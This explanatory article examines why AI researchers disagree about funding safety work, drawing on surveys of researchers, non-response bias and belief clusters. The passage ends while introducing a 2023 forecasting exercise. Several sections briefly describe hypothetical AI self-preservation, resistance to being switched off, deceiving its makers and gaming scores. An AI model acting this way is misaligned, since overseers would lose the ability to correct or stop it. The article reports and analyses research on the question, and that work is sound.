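# Why AI Researchers Disagree About Funding Safety Work: Beliefs, Profit Motives and Uncertainty

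## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI safety?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People work on it in universities, charities, government institutes and AI companies. For more than a decade, they and other AI researchers have argued about how much of this work the world needs. Some think humanity's survival may depend on it, while others, with equally good credentials, think the disasters it aims to prevent are imaginary.

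Arguments about AI safety are hard to follow, partly because people use the same words for different things. Safety work here means research and engineering that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Much of the technical agenda goes back to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophers' worries into five engineering problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). The problems are how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, how to stop it from finding a trick that earns a high score without doing the task, how people can supervise a system whose work they can't fully check, how a system can learn by trial and error without a ruinous error, and how it will behave in conditions unlike those of its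 training.

Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, though people often use the word for the whole field. Safety work also includes control, where researchers look for ways to limit the damage a system could do if its goals turned out to be wrong, and interpretability, where they examine a system's inner workings to find out how it produces its answers.

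The mix of AI safety research has changed quickly. In a count of published papers, *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same years, work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, so they may be unreliable. Someone who formed an opinion of safety research in 2020 may therefore have been judging a rather different kind of work.

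A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and use software tools. A frontier company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, builds the most capable models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though its definition varies between surveys.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard book talk about the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines should give a high estimate for that question, but a low one for a question about extinction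 alone. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They acknowledge that adding this assumption, which was not in the survey question they adapted, may have raised the estimates.

### A short history of the argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined the name "AI safety" in 2010 for a line of research he was advocating, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). The subject then had a reputation as science fiction or pseudoscience, and most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) gives their scepticism as the reason the field began outside universities.

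Some later backers of AI safety work were sceptical at first too. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, did more than any other writer to spread the idea that AI could end humanity. By 2016 Karnofsky's foundation had made risks from advanced AI an official focus of its grants, as Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted publications and found a significant rise in academic research from 2015 onwards.

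The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought many more people into the debate. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such worries and to show people who held them how many others did too.

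The one-sentence statement was easy to sign because it was short. Signatories agreed that the risk deserves attention, but the statement didn't specify how large the risk is, when it might arrive, whether research would reduce it or who should pay for the research. Signatories went on to disagree about nearly everything else.

By autumn 2026 the argument had reached national politics. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew an enormous audience online, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning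 several times since 2023. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to the warning, and that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it. Since repetition can spread true beliefs as easily as false ones, the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

Experts still disagreed. That same month, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense.

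### Five questions that look like one

The question "Is safety work worth funding?" contains at least five separate questions, and people can combine the answers in almost any way.

1. Is there a serious risk? This is the dispute between Amodei and Huang, and the one that makes headlines.
2. How soon? Justen describes many academics as doubtful of the "AGI soon" outlook that dominates the industry. The answer bears on funding in a less obvious way than it seems to. If dangerous systems are forty years off, research on today's models may be wasted; if they are two years off, a research programme that takes five will come too late.
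3. Can research done now reduce the risk? One can be terrified of AI and doubt it. Yudkowsky set out a technical plan for a benevolent AI in 2001 and never found a solution that satisfied him. He now argues for shutting development down.
4. Does safety work deserve money ahead of other harms, such as bias, fraud and job loss?
5. Who should pay: governments, philanthropists, or the companies that build the systems?

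The question of which harms to address first has caused some of the worst feeling, because it divides people who all think that AI does damage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves working to reduce the harms of AI. These researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over what the industry was already doing to people. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* went further and argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms, since the picture of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it and weakens the case for regulation. Branko Marcetic repeated the complaint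 in September 2026 in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*, with war and health care among his examples.

Some work addresses both current harms and future risks. For example, a method that stops a model from helping fraudsters may also help stop it from helping terrorists. But budgets are finite, and money spent studying how a future system might deceive its makers can't also be spent on addressing biased software in courts today.

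Researchers who agree about the size of the risk from AI can still disagree about funding safety research, because they differ on how much it would reduce that risk. Two hypothetical researchers, Ines and Marek, both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%, which was also the median answer to one such question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their government proposes a large programme of safety research. Ines believes it would cut the risk by a tenth, because today's language models already resemble the systems she fears and the lessons will carry over. Marek expects the dangerous systems to use a design nobody has thought of yet, so he believes the programme would cut the risk by only a thousandth. Ines therefore expects it to lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, a hundred times more than the 0.005 points Marek expects. She supports the programme,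 and he would rather spend the money on catching fraudsters.

Now suppose Marek changes his mind and dismisses talk of extinction as nonsense. He also notices that the programme would make current models harder to trick, learns that a levy on frontier companies will pay for it, and votes in favour. Ines, whose estimate is still 5%, votes in favour too, so the two now agree about the funding but about very little else.

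People can form a coalition on AI policy without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI. Justen's list of the measure's opponents includes Steve Bannon, whose wing of the Republican party worries about jobs, child safety and religious values, and the left-wing senators Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

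### The main camps

In his guide, originally a talk for journalists new to the subject, Justen sorts the participants into groups he calls tribes. He discloses that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of safety work, also funds his employer. The first five rows of the table follow his grouping. The last row adds Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

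| Camp | A representative | Position in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Safety camp: those who want a halt | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, so companies must stop building it |
| Safety camp: those who work with companies | Holden Karnofsky | Catastrophe is a real possibility, and a cautious company at the frontier may help to avert it |
| Ethics camp | Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google | AI already harms people, and those harms should come first |
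| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Faster progress is good for humanity, and delay has victims too |
| "Normal technology" | Arvind Narayanan, Princeton University | AI will transform society as electricity did, and is no looming superintelligence |
| Extinction sceptics | Yann LeCun | Fear of extinction by AI is unfounded |

Other accounts identify only three camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) is one, and the notice for a Harvard Law School discussion, *AI Triad* (2025), is another, with its list of accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. The number of camps matters less than how their alliances shift from one question to the next. The people who most fear AI agree on timing with the people most eager for it. As *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* observes, both groups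 expect something like AGI within a few years and think the doubters do harm by denying it. The safety and ethics camps are often allies on regulation but opponents on priorities.

Justen stresses that people within each camp also differ widely. He doesn't count the "normal technology" view as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. Much of the disagreement also never gets written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts because many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation.

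### Why building AI does not make someone an expert on its risks

Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that made today's AI possible. Hinton has put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%, while LeCun isn't worried about extinction at all. Both understand how neural networks work, so their disagreement must come from something else. Building a system and forecasting its future are different skills. An engineer who changes a model can soon test whether the change helped, but someone who predicts the state of AI in 2040 must wait until 2040 to be corrected. Such predictions have a poor record in both directions. Early AI researchers expected human-level machines quickly and were wrong. Hinton believed until about 2023 that general AI was decades away, then sharply shortened his estimate. Forecasters outside the field have made mistakes too. Kestin and Soares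 note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

Assessing risk is a third skill. It requires some knowledge of how organisations fail, how people misuse tools and what happens when a safeguard breaks, which engineers in older industries have studied for decades. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that software engineers and computer scientists dominate the discussion of AI safety and naturally favour technical remedies. Their careers may also affect their estimates. Kestin and Soares (Soares runs an institute that warns of extinction) suggest that AI researchers could be more worried than other people because they see the technical difficulties up close, but that people who worry less could also be more likely to choose AI as a career.

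*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which found that safety specialists form a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and runs some risk of thinking alike. If ten of them give the same estimate, their agreement may reflect fewer than ten independent opinions.

Staff at frontier companies see models before the public does, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) offers this as a reason to take their alarm seriously. They are also well placed to judge whether a particular line of research is likely to work. They have much less authority on whether that research should come before fraud prevention, or whether taxpayers should fund it. An economist or a fraud investigator may have more to contribute on those questions than the person who trained the model.

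## How many AI researchers want more safety research?

About seven in ten AI researchers think society should give safety research a higher priority. The figure comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has questioned researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Yet when a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, only about one in thirty named an existential catastrophe. The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions.

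### What the seven in ten agreed to

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey in the series, which ran in October 2023. Invitations went to every researcher who could be reached and who had published the year before at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Roughly 18,500 invitations went to working addresses, and 2,778 people replied. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of the conferences, but researchers from the added venues held much the same opinions, so the results can still be compared across years.

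*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports the latest results from AI Impacts' survey series, based on answers from 2024. In a separate survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers a similar question in 2019 and published the answers in 2021.

| Survey | Year of answers | Respondents | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
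| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | just under half |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 68% |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2016 and 2019. The share has hardly moved since, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of two points between surveys of this size. (AI Impacts puts most of its questions to a random part of the sample, to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,329 people answered this one.)

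Grace and her colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They defined safety research as work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. Their examples included research on existential risk, making AI systems easier for people to interpret, proving mathematically that software will behave as specified, and policies that would spread the benefits of AI. The 70% who answered "more" may therefore include researchers who don't take the risk of extinction seriously but want more of the other kinds of work.

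Some respondents saw a version of the question that also listed research on reducing bias in AI models as an example of safety research. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between answers to the two versions. If people had taken "safety research" to refer only to the extinction debate, the added example should have changed some answers. The result could mean that most respondents already had a broad idea of safety research, or that they answered from a general feeling and skimmed the examples.

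Respondents also didn't have to say what society should give up in exchange for more safety research, or who should pay for it. People tend to say yes when asked whether a good thing deserves more attention, and a clear majority of AI researchers would probably also support more work on medical uses of AI. So the 70% is decent evidence that researchers don't consider safety research a waste of effort, but much weaker evidence that they would vote for any particular budget.

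But the result is more impressive because each respondent compared the ideal level of safety research with the level at the time, and the field was growing. It was tiny in 2016, and people who answered "more" in 2024 wanted it to grow even though it was already considerably larger. If the growth had satisfied people, the share who answered "more" should have fallen.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

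These answers are consistent if many researchers, like Marek in the previous section, think that alignment matters but that little can be done about it yet, or if researchers simply value their own subjects. A majority want more safety research, but there is considerable doubt about whether alignment, its best-known branch, should come first.

### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

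AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two ways. It asked nearly all respondents a general question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percentage points among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave 5% to the extremely bad outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

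Responses varied widely around the median. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. By 2023, the share who gave it at least a 10% chance had dropped to 38%, though one in ten still put the chance at 25% or more.

In 2023 each respondent also received one of three questions that mentioned extinction. The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The second asked about the same outcomes within the next 100 years, and the third asked only about those caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

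Researchers' median estimate was 10% when the question asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% when it asked about any catastrophe caused by AI. These medians are inconsistent, because the the broader question includes loss of control and so can't have a lower probability. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version. The narrower question probably drew higher estimates because it described a particular way for things to go wrong, which made the danger easier to imagine.

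Other answers were even less stable. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about all *occupations*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the difference in wording probably explains a large part of the nearly seventy-year gap.

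All this suggests that most AI researchers make up a probability of extinction when asked, based on a general sense of how worried they are. A median of 5% should therefore be read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" and not used in calculations as if it were a measurement. That attitude still matters, because most people would want engineers to look into a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, and would want it even more if the engineers admitted that the number was a guess.

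It is also unclear what catastrophe respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on its methods that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those than about extinction. The answers therefore don't fully support a headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction".

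### Why so few name extinction as their biggest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL (2026) argue that surveys asking researchers for probabilities treat them as oracles and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. So they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and gave respondents a blank box to fill in.

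The survey team drew its sample from researchers who had posted AI papers on an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This is a broader group than the one AI Impacts surveys, and includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI. The team wrote to 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses from people working in 92 countries. Just over three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. This may have affected the results, because respondents in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

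Of the 3,718 people who wrote a response, 3.4% (about 125 researchers) named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). More people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk. In a separate question, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

One account of these results, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because people can be concerned about something without it being their greatest concern.

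Suppose a homeowner tells a pollster that her house has a 2% chance of ever burning down, and that her biggest worry about it is the damp in the back bedroom. Her answers are consistent, because she sees the damp every day and is fairly sure it will get worse. She may well still care about fire and be paying for insurance and a smoke alarm, so her answer about the damp would be a poor guide to how much she is willing to spend on fire safety.

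The AI Impacts results include many such people. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. With the same views, they could have answered the UCL survey as the 87% did and written "fake news" in the box. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves cite a survey in which Bao and colleagues classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they expected both high risks and high benefits. The figure for the public was 21%.

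The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the disempowerment category, "Eventual disempowerment of humans", clearly fits the catastrophe that AI Impacts asked about. Adding these three categories to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12%, which is still a small minority but three and a half times the headline number. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the team could put a single answer in up to three categories.

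Most of the common worries on the UCL list are also subjects of safety research. Safety researchers work on stopping criminals from using models to do harm, making systems more reliable, and opening up what respondents called the "black box". Someone whose greatest fear is malicious use has good reason to want more research on preventing it. One respondent in that category wrote that they weren't worried about a superintelligence gone rogue, but about how people would use much stupider AI for their own benefit. This respondent rejects the best-known argument for safety research, but their worry about misuse is another argument for it.

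Judging by the UCL results, fear of extinction is probably not the main reason most researchers who want more safety research want it. The AI Impacts surveys could give the opposite impression, because seven in ten researchers want more safety research and the median researcher gives extinction a 5% chance. If AI researchers divided up a safety budget themselves, they might spend a large part of it on fraud, misinformation and unreliable software.

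### Who answers surveys about AI?

Most researchers who received these invitations ignored them. Those who worry about AI catastrophe may have been more likely to answer than those who think the subject is nonsense. If the people who answered differ in their views from those who didn't, the results will be skewed. This error is called non-response bias, and a larger sample does not correct it.

The error can be large. Imagine a field of 11,000 researchers, in which 2,000 are concerned about an AI catastrophe and 9,000 are not. If 30% of the concerned researchers answer a survey and 10% of the others do, the pollsters receive 600 replies from the first group and 900 from the second. They would report that 40% of the field is concerned, when the true share is about 18%. The pollsters could not detect the mistake from the replies. The overall response rate would be 14%, close to what AI Impacts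 achieved in 2023.

With the same threefold difference in response rates, an observed 70% in favour of more safety research would mean a true share of 44%. The majority would disappear only if supporters were at least 2.3 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

In some real cases, selection is much stronger than this. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% band before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The added assumption and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend. Open letters are even more selective because they collect names from only one side. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of frontier companies, had 1,171 signatories, but that number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

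AI Impacts has tried harder than most to limit self-selection in its surveys. Its 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50, which gave people without strong feelings a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the last page, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction.

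In the most telling check, AI Impacts separated out the respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of passion for the cause, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the topic a particular interest. If all of that 10% wanted more safety research and were removed from the sample, the share in favour would fall from 70% to about 67%.

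So activists can't have produced the result on their own. There could still be a milder bias if people who feel vaguely uneasy about AI were somewhat more willing to spend 15 minutes on questions about its future. The survey team compared respondents with non-respondents on a few traits it could look up, and found small biases in different directions. Women were less likely to answer than men and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to answer, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. A majority of researchers at the leading venues probably want more safety research, but it is unclear whether the true share is 70% or 58%.

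The UCL survey has a bigger non-response problem than the AI Impacts survey, and its published response rate understates the problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. AI Impacts reports a rate of 15%, which also counts everyone who answered any question, but 14% finished its survey. The UCL team did not pay respondents and acknowledges that some self-selection is likely.

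Even so, a large non-response bias would not overturn the UCL finding about extinction. If people whose greatest worry is existential risk were only a third as likely as others to answer, the true share would be just under 10%. A bias large enough for extinction to be the typical researcher's main worry seems implausible.

### Does the question plant the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an existential catastrophe. The UCL team makes a similar complaint and adds that the organisation behind the survey series focuses on existential risk.

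Asking for the probability of human extinction implies that it's reasonable to put a number on it. A respondent who has never considered the matter may feel that zero sounds arrogant, and write 5 because it is a small round number. Dietterich's refusal also shows how framing can cause non-response bias, since a survey that irritates sceptics will get fewer responses from them.

AI Impacts has several replies to this criticism. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. The 2024 survey also gives some evidence about sceptics who stay away, because it included a link through which people could explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve did so, and two gave reasons like Dietterich's. Grace infers that such refusals might account for about a tenth of non-respondents, but she doesn't rely on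 a sample of twelve, which is too small for a firm estimate. She also varied the names and logos on the 2022 invitations, including those of institutes known for their work on existential risk, and saw no systematic effect on who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

The most troubling evidence is an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite against their own results. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer as "1 in" some number.

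If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 5% would mean nothing. Grace doubts that they would, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole percentage, would more naturally put 0% or 1% than 5%. Besides, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across a few rare events, give estimates as high as other people's or somewhat higher. This reply is fair but not decisive, since people who find a risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Giving the lightning example to a random half of the next sample could settle the question.

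An open question like UCL's avoids suggesting an answer, but it favours whatever comes to mind first, which in the summer of 2024 was likely to be something in the news or in the respondent's own work. Dietterich's objection is much weaker against the question about safety research than against the questions about extinction. Respondents to the safety research question had to choose between more, less and about the same, and three of the four examples they read had no particular connection to extinction.

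### Views since 2024

The UCL survey and every survey in the table collected their answers before the advances of 2026, including those whose results came out that year. In 2023, respondents expected it would be 19 years before an AI system could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Less than three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* stated that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research altogether. Researchers who made the 2023 forecast may have changed many of their views since then.

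Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years. Over the same period, the share who wanted safety research prioritised more rose by only about one percentage point, and the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. Researchers' opinions about how soon powerful AI will arrive seem only loosely connected to their opinions about how much safety research is needed.

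Newer evidence concerns a related question, whether AI development should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. By contrast, when AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of global AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. In the 2024 UCL survey, about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025).

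These figures may reflect a steady turn towards caution, but they are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" but be happy with the current speed, or want to restrain a few frontier companies but hope that AI in general moves faster. Non-response could also account for much of the change. If researchers who favour slowing down were twice as likely as others to answer the latest survey, a result of one half would mean that only a third of researchers favour it, about the same share as in 2023.

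Sandle presents the survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but it was never that confined, since a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey already preferred a slower pace. People can also want a slower pace without wanting to fund safety research. Many want more time so that researchers can make the systems safer, but Yudkowsky has little hope of that, and a researcher who fears mainly for jobs might not care much whether anyone solves alignment.

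## Which beliefs separate the concerned from the sceptical?

Experts who fear an AI catastrophe tend to picture advanced AI as an agent with its own aims and reasons to resist control, while sceptics tend to picture a tool that does what people built it to do and stops when they switch it off. They also disagree about how much evidence there should be before people act on a frightening prediction. Argument does little to change these beliefs. In 2023, researchers paid 22 well-informed people to argue about the risk for eight weeks, and the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

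### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out which beliefs go with worry and which with scepticism. ("P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and members of ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study.

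Field based the questions on interviews from 2022, in which Vael Gates put the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and turned the nine most common into statements for respondents to rate on a five-point scale. The last column of the table marks the statements that Field uses to define the tool and agent views.

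| Statement | Agreed | View |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Agent |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | – |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in advanced AIs | 51% | Agent |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI | 43% | Tool |
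| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | – |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | Tool |
| People can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Tool |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | – |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | – |

People who agreed with one of the tool statements were more likely to agree with the others, and to want AGI soon. The example of turning an AI off shows why these beliefs are related. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software has no reason to expect it to resist being closed. On the agent view, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted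 anyone to build AGI.

Field did not sort the respondents into two camps, and many would probably not fit neatly into either. The beliefs are only loosely related, and the average answer to the statement that AIs will be tools was almost exactly neutral. Since 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% called those risks overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. This is reasonable, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still expect the people who build the technology to worry about it.

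Researchers can be sceptical about catastrophe without opposing safety work. Only 17% agreed that safety work wastes time, so at least a quarter of all respondents thought the risks were overstated but did not dismiss the work. The 17% may be a little low because the statement combined two complaints, and someone who finds safety work useless but harmless might not have agreed with it.

The answers about AGI are probably the most out of date. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and surveyed respondents before the advances of 2026. Fewer of them might now say AGI is too far away to worry about.

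### Do sceptics know less about safety?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they reject its premises. Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

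The evidence for Field's explanation is weak. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity with the idea therefore accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation).

The percentages for scalable oversight also rest on very few people. Around 25 respondents knew the idea well, so the 15% represents about four of them. The 25 presumably included most of the safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people, but every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so perhaps only seven answered these questions. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. Safety researchers both know the field's vocabulary and worry about AI risk, so including a handful of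 them would produce some correlation even if there were none among everyone else.

People can come across an idea without learning its name. For example, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, the central idea of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew the term. Similarly, 41% barely knew of Markov random fields, a concept taught in machine learning courses, but that doesn't mean they don't understand machine learning.

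Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether reading about safety makes people worry or people who already worry are more likely to read about it. In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random: a piece by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change could have been due to chance, and responses to the four passages were similar. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is weak evidence about what years of familiarity might do.

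The Harvard book talk had a clearer effect on newcomers. Kestin and Soares report that of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So an hour of talk and questions can raise newcomers' estimates, at least among those who choose to attend. But before the talk, attendees who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew little. This counts somewhat against Field's explanation, though the evidence is limited because novices with no interest in the subject presumably didn't attend.

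A better test would take capable sceptics, make sure that they understood the case for concern, and see whether they changed their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a test, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In the institute's tournament the year before, AI experts had thought extinction by AI much more likely than superforecasters did, and neither group had persuaded the other. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting world events, but some readers suspected that they had never properly thought the arguments through.

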